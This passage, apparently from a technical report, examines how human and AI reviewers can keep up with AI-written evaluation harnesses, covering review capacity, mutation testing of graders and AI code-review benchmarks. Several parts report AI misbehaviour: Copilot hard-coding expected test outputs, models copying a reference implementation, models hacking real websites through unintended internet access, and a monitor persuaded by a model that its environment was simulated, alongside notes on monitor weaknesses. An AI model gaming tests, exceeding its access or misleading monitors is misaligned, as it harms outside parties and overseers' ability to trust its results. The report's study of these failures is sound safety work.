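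The AI reviewer was ChatGPT with GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A better model would miss fewer defects, but human reviewers would also have less reason to search beyond its list, and the defects it missed would probably be harder to find. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. This keeps their first reading independent but doesn't make it any faster.

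### Plausible faults

Spinellis argues that faults in AI-written code are harder to see than faults in human-written code. Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as slips, overload or a misunderstood specification, and a colleague who thinks differently can often spot the mistake. A language model generates the most probable continuation of a text, so its code looks right even when it is wrong. In open-ended answers to the survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners also described the difficulty of validating plausible code.

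Spinellis argues that someone who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But if an AI's change has already passed the automatic tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it and never find out that they didn't. A reviewer can do the same with a colleague's code, but then the colleague at least had to understand it.

Neither argument comes with new data, and the evidence for the first is mixed. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, which fits the claim. But they also described some of its mistakes as ridiculous, and these would not look plausible to a human reader. Copilot wrote a constructor that gave a lion feathers, and in another task it wrote the expected outputs of the sample tests into the program.

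Copilot was a much weaker model then, and current models make subtler mistakes. The banking grader by GPT-6 Astra described earlier had a sensible list of permitted operations that lacked one harmless lookup, which is much closer to the kind of fault Spinellis has in mind. Agents' ability to run tests is a better reason than word prediction to expect such faults. An agent can revise its code until the tests pass, which removes the faults that tests catch and leaves the others for the reviewer.

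However, people also test their code before review, and their faults can look as plausible as an AI's. SWE-Lancer's password-protected test archive looked like a precaution, and the penalty in METR's curve-fitting code looked like an ordinary constant. To show that AI-written faults are harder to find, an experiment would have to give reviewers comparable faults written by people and by AI, in equally complex code, without telling them who wrote it. None of the experiments described here does this. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code, and the one AI-written snippet in the Microsoft study had no seeded bugs.

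The fluency of AI-written code may affect reviewers' judgment even if its faults are no different from those in human-written code. In the patch experiment by Iannone and colleagues, 80 of the 93 participants said readability had influenced their choices, and 76 said the same of comments. The professionals mentioned how easy a patch was to understand in 43% of their explanations and its security in 27%, although the task was to fix a security flaw. Coding agents readily produce readable names and plentiful comments, which gives their code an advantage with such reviewers whether or not it works.

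This habit did no harm in the experiment, because both patches were sound and participants knew that both had passed their tests. The few participants who saw a conflict between readability and security mostly chose security. These results make it reasonable to suspect that good comments make reviewers accept a wrong patch, but nobody has shown this.

Of the three possible influences, complexity has the best support as a cause of accepting wrong code, though only from one experiment on small edits. The effect of fluency is plausible but untested. Labelling code as AI-written has little measurable effect on professionals, and it can raise or lower students' trust. Labelling is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and may have helped the participants who were repairing Copilot's code, but it isn't a reliable way to make reviewers read more carefully.

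A harness team could run the missing experiment on its own code. It could plant a defect in each of a few dozen graders, then prepare a plain version and a fluent version with helpful comments. Each reviewer would see only one version of a given grader, randomly labeled as written by a human or an AI, and the team would count the defects found. If reviewers missed more defects in the fluent versions, the team could remove an agent's comments and summaries before the first reading and restore them afterwards.

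## How much code reviewers can read, and how much is being written

Even reviewers with a high detection rate can only find faults in code they have time to read. Coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code to review, while human reading speed has hardly changed.

### The arithmetic of review capacity

Suppose a company's coding agents write ten evaluation harnesses a week, each 20,000 lines long. These numbers are only illustrative. If L is the number of lines written per week, r the lines a person reads per hour and h the hours each person spends reading per week, the number of reviewers needed is

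N = L / (r × h)

At 200 to 400 lines an hour, which is within the range of published reading speeds, 200,000 lines take 500 to 1,000 hours to read, or the full working week of 12.5 to 25 people. If the company follows Fagan's limit of four hours of inspection a day, each person reads for 20 hours a week, and the company needs 25 to 50 people. These figures assume that only one person reads each line, and only once.

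The result depends heavily on the size of the harness. If each harness had 3,700 lines, like the one Gilda and Gilda described, reviewing ten would take 93 to 185 hours, or five to nine people at 20 hours a week. A large AI company could staff that, but most research groups could not.

Suppose the company has three reviewers who each read for 20 hours a week at 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 18,000 lines a week, which is less than one of the ten large harnesses. If a person must read each harness before anyone uses it, the queue grows by 182,000 lines a week. After four weeks, a new harness would wait about 40 weeks for a reader. To avoid a queue, each reviewer would have to read 3,333 lines an hour, nearly one line per second. If they kept to their normal speed and the company used the harnesses anyway, 91% of the code would go unread.

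Queuing code until someone reviews it keeps unread code from affecting the scores, but the wait is hard to accept when a model has a release date. The Anthropic staff who had Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluation infrastructure could not have waited 40 weeks for a reviewer.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm that had to make this choice for ordinary commercial software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study, first published in July 2026 and revised that December, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

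The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were AI-written. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

Hiring did not reduce the load on each reviewer. If total volume grew 3.1-fold and output per developer grew 2.1-fold, the number of active developers must have grown about 1.5-fold, the same as the number of reviewers. Where the same people write and review code, each new colleague adds code to the review queue as well as reviewing some of it, so a tool that doubles everyone's output also doubles the amount each person has to review.

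Counting pull requests probably understates the increase, because they also became longer. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the average length grew in the same proportion, each reviewer faced about 3.5 times as many lines as before.

The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with at least one automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

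| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, but this pattern is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest quickly.

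Pull requests also took longer to merge. He and colleagues measured the time from the first saved change to the merge and reported the 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten pull requests were merged. For those with a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped detailed human review. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval. The overall figure alone would therefore give the false impression that reviewers had caught up.

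AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have been more careful with them, as the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they were, or the changes may have been harder to understand for reasons other than size.

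### Reverts as a measure of quality

He et al. found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The number of reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, while pull requests in general grew 1.8-fold. If less human review had let many more defects through, one might expect the share of reverts to have risen. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was about as likely to submit a new feature in the same repository as a bug fix.

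This is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse, which is all that He and colleagues conclude from it. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't measure how often AI-labelled changes were themselves undone later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, which may suggest that quality fell. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

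The revert rate is a much weaker measure for an evaluation harness, because somebody has to notice a defect before anyone reverts the change that caused it. A harness team could have a low, stable revert rate while reporting many wrong scores.

The study also has limits as evidence about AI. The company was enthusiastic about AI, had many new repositories and did not cap engineers' spending on the tools, so its increase in volume may be larger than elsewhere. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and estimates of the jump in output when they started range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The main estimate, which also counts the gain from continued use, is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from other changes that affected everyone at once, which may include better models and AI reviewers.

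That uncertainty hardly matters for the capacity problem, because the load per reviewer doubled whatever caused the extra output. It matters more for the fall in human review, because the company introduced AI reviewers for nearly everyone at about the time of the order, leaving no comparison group on the old process. Reviewers may have stopped reading because they were overloaded, because an AI reviewer had already checked the change, or because the company changed its rules.

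### Is review what holds software back?

A larger study suggests that much of the extra code never becomes finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub activity with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work alone on a whole task.

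The increase was smaller at each later stage of production:

| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for releases covers autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an account published by MIT's business school, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents because those agents cannot release software.

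Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, including the review of pull requests. Their model of software production contains a term for AI output that people have to check:

usable AI output = min(a, φ × h)

Here a is the amount the AI produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount they can review per hour. This is the same calculation as for the ten harnesses. If the AI writes 200,000 lines and people spend 60 hours reviewing them at 300 lines an hour, the usable output is 18,000 lines, and writing another 200,000 would not increase it.

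The model then combines each stage's output with the human or AI effort that the next stage requires. The researchers use the shrinking gains to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the work that follows it. Suppose a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. At that elasticity, and with no extra effort at the next stage, doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

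These results are consistent with review being a bottleneck, but other causes could also explain them. Most of the decline, from 17.3 times to 2.8 times, happens between lines of code and commits, before a developer normally asks a colleague for a review. Some of the extra lines may be discarded drafts or wordier code. Later, people also have to test the software, decide what to include and plan a release. A team that releases monthly would show no increase in releases even if each version contained three times as many features. According to Eastwood, Demirer also blames technical and mechanical tasks that AI does badly.

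The model's assumption that unreviewed AI output is worthless also conflicts with what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where about a third of pull requests got no human review and most of the code was still merged. Unread evaluation code is likely to be used too, because a harness produces a score whether or not anyone has read it. The shortage of reviewers may therefore lead less to delays than to scores that rest on unread code.

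### AI-written code at Anthropic

The gap between how much code is written and how much reviewers can read can become large at an AI laboratory that writes many harnesses. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

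The 80% figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably too low, since the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. These figures cover the company's code in general, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for evaluation harnesses. A harness that a researcher builds for one experiment could easily count as experimental code, where Claude's share seems to be higher.

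Anthropic acknowledges that an eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in useful work, but reviewers have more to read even if many of the added lines achieve little. An engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 32 hours a week to read the same proportion at the same speed. Anthropic says human code review "has become a new bottleneck" as the company produces more code.

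In one of its examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If each fix took fifteen minutes to read, reading them all would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is far less than four years, but still a lot to add to one person's job.

Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that its research is significantly faster because Claude writes most of its code, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap between eight times the code and less than twice the research speed resembles the pattern in Demirer and colleagues' data, though review may not be the main cause in either case.

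The risk report also describes how little of the agents' activity people read directly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes its account of the system that monitors Claude's use inside the company. Claude models screen much of the traffic from coding agents, another automatic stage filters the alarms, and researchers then read the transcripts of about 50 agent runs a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems. A METR staff member who tested the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

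This monitoring looks for sabotage, deception and attempts to weaken security. It isn't meant to find errors such as a wrong rounding rule in a grader, so it can't replace code review. As at the company in He and colleagues' study, machines cover most of the volume and people read a small remainder.

The report describes a review of pull requests by Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers from this that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. That may be true, but the description doesn't establish it, because a pull request can have both an automated and a human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 84% of pull requests had an automated review and 68% had a human one, so at least 52% had both.

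Mowshowitz also points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large review of past runs, which it began after similar problems at OpenAI. Mowshowitz does not say who wrote the faulty setup or whether anyone had reviewed it.

### What could reduce the reading

The capacity calculation assumes that a person should read every line, but the quality of the code is one good reason to doubt this. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, and the company expected it to be better within a year. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% that month, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged success partly by whether the user had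 to correct the work, so work containing a mistake that the user overlooked could count as a success.

Eight times as much code with the same defect density would contain eight times as many defects. To keep the total constant, the density would have to fall to an eighth. But for someone who relies on a single score, the number of faults in the harness that produced it matters more than the total across the company. Halving the defect density of a harness of the same length halves its defects on average, however many other harnesses the company writes. Better code therefore helps, unless agents also write longer harnesses to do the same job. He and colleagues found that lines per pull request rose while the number of files did not, and they suggest wordier AI code as a possible reason.

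Smaller changes would make each review easier, but there is little sign so far that changes are getting smaller. At the company in the study, the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Splitting a new harness into twenty pull requests might help reviewers concentrate, but they would still have to read the same amount of code.

Reusing code would save much more reading time. Suppose that each of the ten harnesses has 18,000 lines of shared code and only 2,000 lines of its own. Once reviewers have read the shared code, they face 20,000 new lines a week instead of 200,000. That takes 50 to 100 hours, or 2.5 to 5 people at 20 hours a week. Because the shared code needs only one reading, reviewers could read it slowly. At 125 lines an hour, the rate of IBM's systems programmers, this would take 144 hours. The saving lasts only as long as agents don't change the shared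 code, and a fault in that code would affect all ten harnesses.

Companies can also decide that some work needs no specialist reader. After gaining confidence in Claude's risk ratings, Anthropic began letting teams approve their own projects in its security review when Claude rates the launch as low-risk. It reports that automating the review saved most of the security team's time. The review assesses a project's design and security risks, not the correctness of its code. A similar rule for harnesses would need a rating of how much damage a wrong score could do, which depends on who uses the score and for what. People with limited time can also read a random sample of the code.

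Automatic checks have the strongest evidence in their favour. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before it can be merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai, and missed the rest. The company's normal process had missed all of these bugs, so the AI reviewer is a real gain, and it takes almost no human time.

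Anthropic could make this estimate because the website had visibly failed and engineers had traced the causes. A harness team would need a list of its past grading faults to make the same estimate, and any such list is probably far from complete.

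## Testing the grader by running it

A team can also check a grader without reading its code, by running it on answers whose correct verdicts are known. Such tests take minutes of computer time, and a person has to look only when a verdict is wrong. They also cover data files that a reviewer may never open, such as the sales harness's hidden table, which was missing a row.

### Four answers with known verdicts

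The simplest test is to run the grader on the reference solution, which it must accept. Anthropic recommends having a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and the grader is set up correctly. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, can run all the reference solutions with one command, and its instructions use this command to confirm that the installation works. A failure points to a missing package, a wrong file path or a grader that rejects everything. But the sales harness's grader accepts its reference solution, which prints 48.10, despite having two faults, and a grader that accepts everything would also pass this test.

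One run may not be enough, because some tests give different results on the same code. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which adds machine-checked proofs to programming benchmarks, found 23 cases where a project's own tests passed only after a retry. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written tests, runs each test three times on the reference program and drops any whose behaviour changes.

The grader must fail an empty answer, which is what a model that does nothing submits. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, requires this test as well as the reference run. In the sales harness, the test exposes a fault outside the grader. There is no `summarize.py` to run, so the grader's command raises an error, the reporting code skips all five trials, and the harness divides zero by zero. A team that ran the grader alone would see an error and might mistake it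 for a rejection.

These two runs can also find faults in AI-written tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating by giving models tests that no honest solution can pass. A language model made these tests by altering existing ones from SWE-bench, so both the original fix and an empty patch should fail them. One or the other passed 8.8% of the tests altered in one way and 3.4% of those altered in another, and the team removed those tests. However, an empty answer is so easy to reject that even a grader that checks only whether `summarize.py` exists would handle both runs correctly.

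A known-wrong answer is harder for a grader to reject if it contains a mistake that a model might make. The program that counts blank amounts as zero is a good choice for the sales task. The grader accepts it, so the team learns about the false pass. A single wrong answer would also have exposed the uncalled MBPP assertions. For bug-fixing tasks, the code before the fix can serve as the wrong answer. *SWE-Proof* required its specifications to reject 1,709 unfixed programs, and they rejected them all, but each wrong answer tests for only one mistake.

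Running the grader on a correct answer written differently from the first solution shows whether the grader is too strict. For the sales task, the program that prints 48.1 would reveal the false fail. This test takes more work because somebody has to write a second solution without copying the first. Even if that solution passes, a correct answer in a third style may still fail.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two easy tests miss. They had coding agents write tests for 619 programming tasks, then ran those tests on 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones. The best agent configuration, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that rejected the unfixed code and accepted the reference solution on 59% of tasks. Its tests also classified every other patch correctly on only 9% of tasks. On average, they rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of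 correct ones, so a team that tried them only on wrong patches would have thought they worked very well.

The 9% reflects a severe standard, because each task had about 133 patches and a single mistake meant failure. Lu and colleagues had also removed tasks that their agents found easy. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the official tests, but those tests can be questionable. For a bug in the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of network addresses, although the bug report doesn't specify an order.

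### Mutation testing

Mutation testing extends the known-wrong answer to many small mistakes at once. It has five steps:

1. Take a solution known to be correct.
2. Make one small change to it, such as replacing a plus with a minus. The altered program is called a mutant.
3. Repeat this with other changes, and run the grader on every mutant.
4. Set aside any mutant that still behaves correctly, because the grader should accept it.
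5. Divide the number of wrong mutants the grader accepted by the total number of wrong mutants.

The result is an estimate of the false-pass rate. Researchers usually report the mutation score instead, which is the share of incorrect programs that the grader rejects. A grader that rejects everything would get a perfect mutation score, so *TestSuiteBench* counts only tests that the reference program passes.

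The core of the reference solution for the sales task might look like this:

```python
total, count = 0, 0
for row in table:
    if row["amount"] == "":
        continue
    total = total + float(row["amount"])
    count = count + 1
print(f"{total / count:.2f}")
```

Here are ten mutants and their results on the hidden table, which contains 40.00, 47.30 and 57.00:

| Change | Output | Grader |
|---|---|---|
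| Divide by `count - 1` | 72.15 | Rejects |
| Leave out the division | 144.30 | Rejects |
| Replace `total` with each amount instead of adding it | 19.00 | Rejects |
| Skip the first row | 52.15 | Rejects |
| Print one decimal place | 48.1 | Rejects |
| Print no decimal places | 48 | Rejects |
| Count a blank as zero | 48.10 | Accepts |
| Stop at the first blank (`break` instead of `continue`) | 48.10 | Accepts |
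| Skip zeros as well as blanks | 48.10 | Accepts |
| Read the rows in reverse order | 48.10 | Accepts, correctly |

Nine of the mutants are wrong and the grader accepts three of them, so the estimated false-pass rate is 33%.

If the grader compared numbers instead of text, it would stop rejecting correct programs that print 48.1, but it would also accept the mutant that prints only one decimal place. The estimate would then rise to four in nine, or 44%. On this table, that mutant and those correct programs print the same text, so no grader could tell them apart, and the team has to change the data too. With the amounts 40.00, blank, 0.00, 47.30 and 57.02, the right answer is 36.08, and a grader that compares numbers rejects all nine wrong mutants.

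Mutants can also help decide how much test data is enough. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes Questioner, a system that grades programming exercises by comparing a student's program with a reference solution on generated inputs. In one exercise, it needed 21 rounds of inputs to catch all nine mutants.

If the 33% applied to a model that truly solves 60% of its attempts, false passes would add 13 points to its score. But the estimate gives every mutant equal weight, while real models make some mistakes much more often than others. The original grader would accept most wrong attempts at the sales task if most of them counted blanks as zero, but almost none if most of them crashed.

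*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* found that an AI-written grader can reject every mutant and still perform badly on real answers. In its system, SessionFarmer, one AI session creates the mutants by breaking the reference solution in several ways, and another writes the grader without seeing them. One mutant changed an "and" to an "or" in a server's access check, so that a list containing only address ranges let everyone in. The first tests missed it because they had tried only lists that mixed ranges with single addresses.

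The first graders missed 271 of 1,307 mutants, and the final graders had to reject all of them. The researchers then ran 30 of the revised graders on patches from two models, with GPT-6 Astra judging which patches were correct. Making the graders more tolerant of unusual correct answers had cut the share of correct patches they rejected from 68% to 34% for one model and from 81% to 49% for the other. It had also raised the share of wrong patches they accepted, from 8% to 24% for the first model and from 13% to 30% for the second.

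More realistic mutants may narrow the gap. *LoLBench* (2026) changes one section of a written proposal and has a language model alter the reference solution to match, so the resulting mistakes resemble those of a programmer who misread the requirements. The original tests caught 61% of 1,688 such wrong solutions, and the expanded tests caught 96%. The 96% figure probably overstates how well the tests would catch new mistakes, because the team had used the same mutants to find what the original tests missed.

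### How added tests changed published scores

In 2023, HumanEval was a standard measure of coding ability, with an average of 9.6 tests for each of its 164 problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) introduced EvalPlus, which raised the average to 764. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs for each problem, a program altered these to make many more (such as by adding 1 to a number), and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. On the expanded tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded ones.

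EvalPlus also provides evidence on how artificial faults compare with real ones. Liu and colleagues looked for small sets of tests that could replace the full set, which lowered GPT-4's score to 76.2%. Tests selected for catching mutants (programs with artificial faults) lowered it only to 82.9%. Tests selected for catching other models' wrong answers lowered it to 78.7%, though this approach took slightly more tests per problem (13.8 against 11.4). A harness team should therefore save wrong answers from earlier models and run them again whenever the grader changes.

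The number of wrong patches found on SWE-bench Verified has depended heavily on how the added tests were made. SWE-ABS's tests rejected about a fifth of the 11,041 accepted patches, while UTBoost's rejected only 105. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), put the share of wrong patches at 7.8%.

For SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues had a language model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to reject them. In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, and new tests aimed at lines that no test had run raised the number of tasks with newly rejected patches only from 190 to 198. Adding the tests written to reject the wrong patches raised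 it to 251.

The method also worked on 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Scores there fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so a benchmark that is difficult for models can still have weak tests.

Added tests can introduce faults. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 Verified tasks by hand and found that 53 had new tests tied too closely to the reference solution. They corrected these, but leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683. Adding tests can only turn passes into failures, so it can remove false passes but not false failures.

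### Tests for the aggregation code

Aggregation code is easier to test than a grader because anyone can work out the right total for a short list of results. In the sales harness, the team would first have to separate the scoring from the code that runs the trials. It could then check the scoring function like this:

```
results = 6 passes, 3 fails, 1 crash

check score(results, expected = 10) is 60%
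check score(shuffled results, expected = 10) is 60%
check score(results + 1 timeout, expected = 11) is 54.5%
check score(results - 1 fail, expected = 10) stops with "1 result missing"
```

The current rule fails the first check because it leaves out the crash and gives a score of six out of nine, or 67%. Shuffling catches code that depends on the order of the tasks, such as a loop that stops at the first crash. The timeout should lower the score, since the model did not finish. A missing result should stop the calculation, because silently dropping a failed task would raise the score to 67%.

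A team may prefer other rules, but its expected numbers should match the rules it announces. Lu and colleagues keep missing verdicts in the denominator so that failing to produce a verdict can never improve a score. Dropping timeouts can reverse real rankings as well as the invented one given earlier. In SessionFarmer's results, GLM-5.2 in one agent harness passed the tests in 25.9% of the runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Terra in another passed in 25.7%. Counting timeouts as failures lowers the figures to about 24.9% and 25.6%, which puts Terra ahead.

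None of these checks would catch a wrong verdict recorded before the scoring function receives it, as happened in Gilda and Gilda's harness when every failed script counted as a success. To test the whole path from submission to score, the team can submit the reference solution for half of the tasks and an empty answer for the other half, which must score exactly 50%. If all the tasks resembled the sales task, the harness would report 100%, because every empty answer would cause an error and drop out of the count.

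### Reading the logs after a run

Some faults appear only when a real model does something no test tried. The audit that produced Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks, included the logs of earlier runs. In one source benchmark, the environment never sent the events the task depended on, so every trial timed out and the task looked very hard. In another, the model's container held a copy of the reference implementation, and stronger models copied it. Copying like this can make a score misleading even when the grader judges the copied code correctly.

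Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the unintended internet access mentioned earlier. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. The instructions in the affected evaluations told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the environments knew about the open connection until this review.

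Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies and does not say whether an AI wrote any of the setup. A code reviewer could have missed it, since each company might have assumed that the other was blocking the connection. Before the evaluation started, the harness could have tried to open a public web page from inside the environment and stopped if the page loaded. This simple test would have been more reliable than code review. Anthropic says that careful checks of all internet access paths could have helped prevent the incidents.

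People could not have read all those logs. Terminal-Bench reports that its reviewers needed about ten minutes per trial to label failures, and at that rate 141,006 runs would take about 23,500 hours. Anthropic used an AI agent to search the logs, and the search missed some. Anthropic later found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million logs for signs such as public web addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged logs, and found no other cases of similar severity.

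The model's own text in a log can also mislead the reader. When Anthropic tested new AI monitors on the incidents, one type of monitor missed a case because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. A record of the network connections would not have had this weakness.

### When the grader and its tests share a mistake

Most of these tests depend on somebody's idea of the right answer. An AI that misunderstands a task can repeat the mistake in the known-wrong answers as well as in the reference solution and the grader. If the sales table lists items instead of orders, as in the earlier example, the mutants are all small changes to the wrong calculation. Once the team has repaired the table and the comparison, every test passes, but the harness still measures the average item instead of the average order.

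SessionFarmer uses separate sessions to write the task, the grader and a trial solution, but all three sessions run the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the mutants from the session that writes the grader prevents it from copying them, but two sessions could still misread a requirement in the same way. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

Reference solutions written by people have similar faults. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to check whether a date was valid, lacked a pair of brackets and rejected December 31, 1999. Any test that took its expected output from that program would have required the wrong answer. The team found the defects by writing new solutions and comparing the outputs, a method that misses any mistake the old and new solutions share.

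A person should therefore supply the expected results that depend on what the evaluation is for:

- **For each task**, the correct output for one small input, worked out by hand. Someone who wants the average order value would write 72.15 for the original hidden table, and the reference solution's 48.10 would reveal the misunderstanding. An expert should also supply a plausible wrong answer and an unusual correct one.
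- **For the aggregation**, the score for a short list that includes a crash, a timeout, a missing result and a rerun. Whether each of these counts against the model is a decision about what the score means.
- **For the environment**, the actions that must fail, such as reaching the internet or opening the grader's files.

Working out one output for each of 100 tasks would take a little over eight hours at five minutes each, and the list for the shared code has to be made only once. The person should write the numbers down before seeing the AI's, because someone who sees 48.10 first will probably check the arithmetic, find it correct and approve it.

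## AI reviewers as first readers

A test of the grader catches only the mistakes someone thought to test for. An AI reviewer can look for others because it can read the whole harness with little effort. As a first reader, it reads the code before any person does and produces a short list of suspected faults. Anyone using the list needs to know how many real faults it misses and how many of its entries are false alarms.

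### How an AI review works

For an ordinary pull request, the AI receives the repository, the changed lines and the author's description. To review a harness properly, it also needs each task's instruction, grader, reference solution and data files, and a statement of what the score is for. An AI that saw only the sales harness's grader could notice that comparing text would reject 48.1, but it would need to compare the hidden table with the sentence about blank amounts to find the missing row.

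The AI then opens files, searches the code and, if the team allows it, runs commands. Running code can prove that a suspected flaw is real. In the sales harness, the AI could write a program that counts blanks as zero, submit it to the grader and see it pass.

Finally, the AI writes up its findings, usually with the most serious first. A person may read only the top few, or none if the team uses the AI as an automatic gate that returns "pass" or "fail". A fault can therefore get through review because the AI missed it, ranked it too low, or described it but still approved the change.

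### CRBugBench

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark for AI reviewers, CRBugBench, from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 public tasks from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug was found later, and the team traced it to the pull request that introduced it. Another 800 tasks come from two very large private repositories at one company.

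The AI received the repository as it stood at the time, the change, and the pull request's title and description. The team restricted the AI's internet access and did not tell it that the change contained a bug. Three language models then voted on whether any of its findings described the known bug. The team checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of the public tasks. Opus 4.6, about five months older, did so in 47.7%.

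| Reviewer and findings counted | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, first finding only | 48.3% | 36.2% | 42.3% |
| Opus 5, top five | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Opus 5, top ten | 86.0% | 68.6% | 77.3% |
| Opus 4.6, first finding only | 45.4% | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| Opus 4.6, top five | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

The newer model leads Opus 4.6 by 24 points over the top five findings but by only 6 on the first finding alone. Much of its advantage comes from longer lists, since it wrote about six findings per review and Opus 4.6 wrote about two. Longer lists catch more bugs but take people more time to read.

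An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. If the company with ten new 20,000-line harnesses a week split that code into changes of 189 lines (the median in the public tasks), it would need about 1,060 reviews a week, costing roughly $3,100. Checking the top five findings from each review, at two minutes per finding, would take about 175 hours. This is much less than the 500 to 1,000 hours needed to read the code, but it is still full-time work for more than four people.

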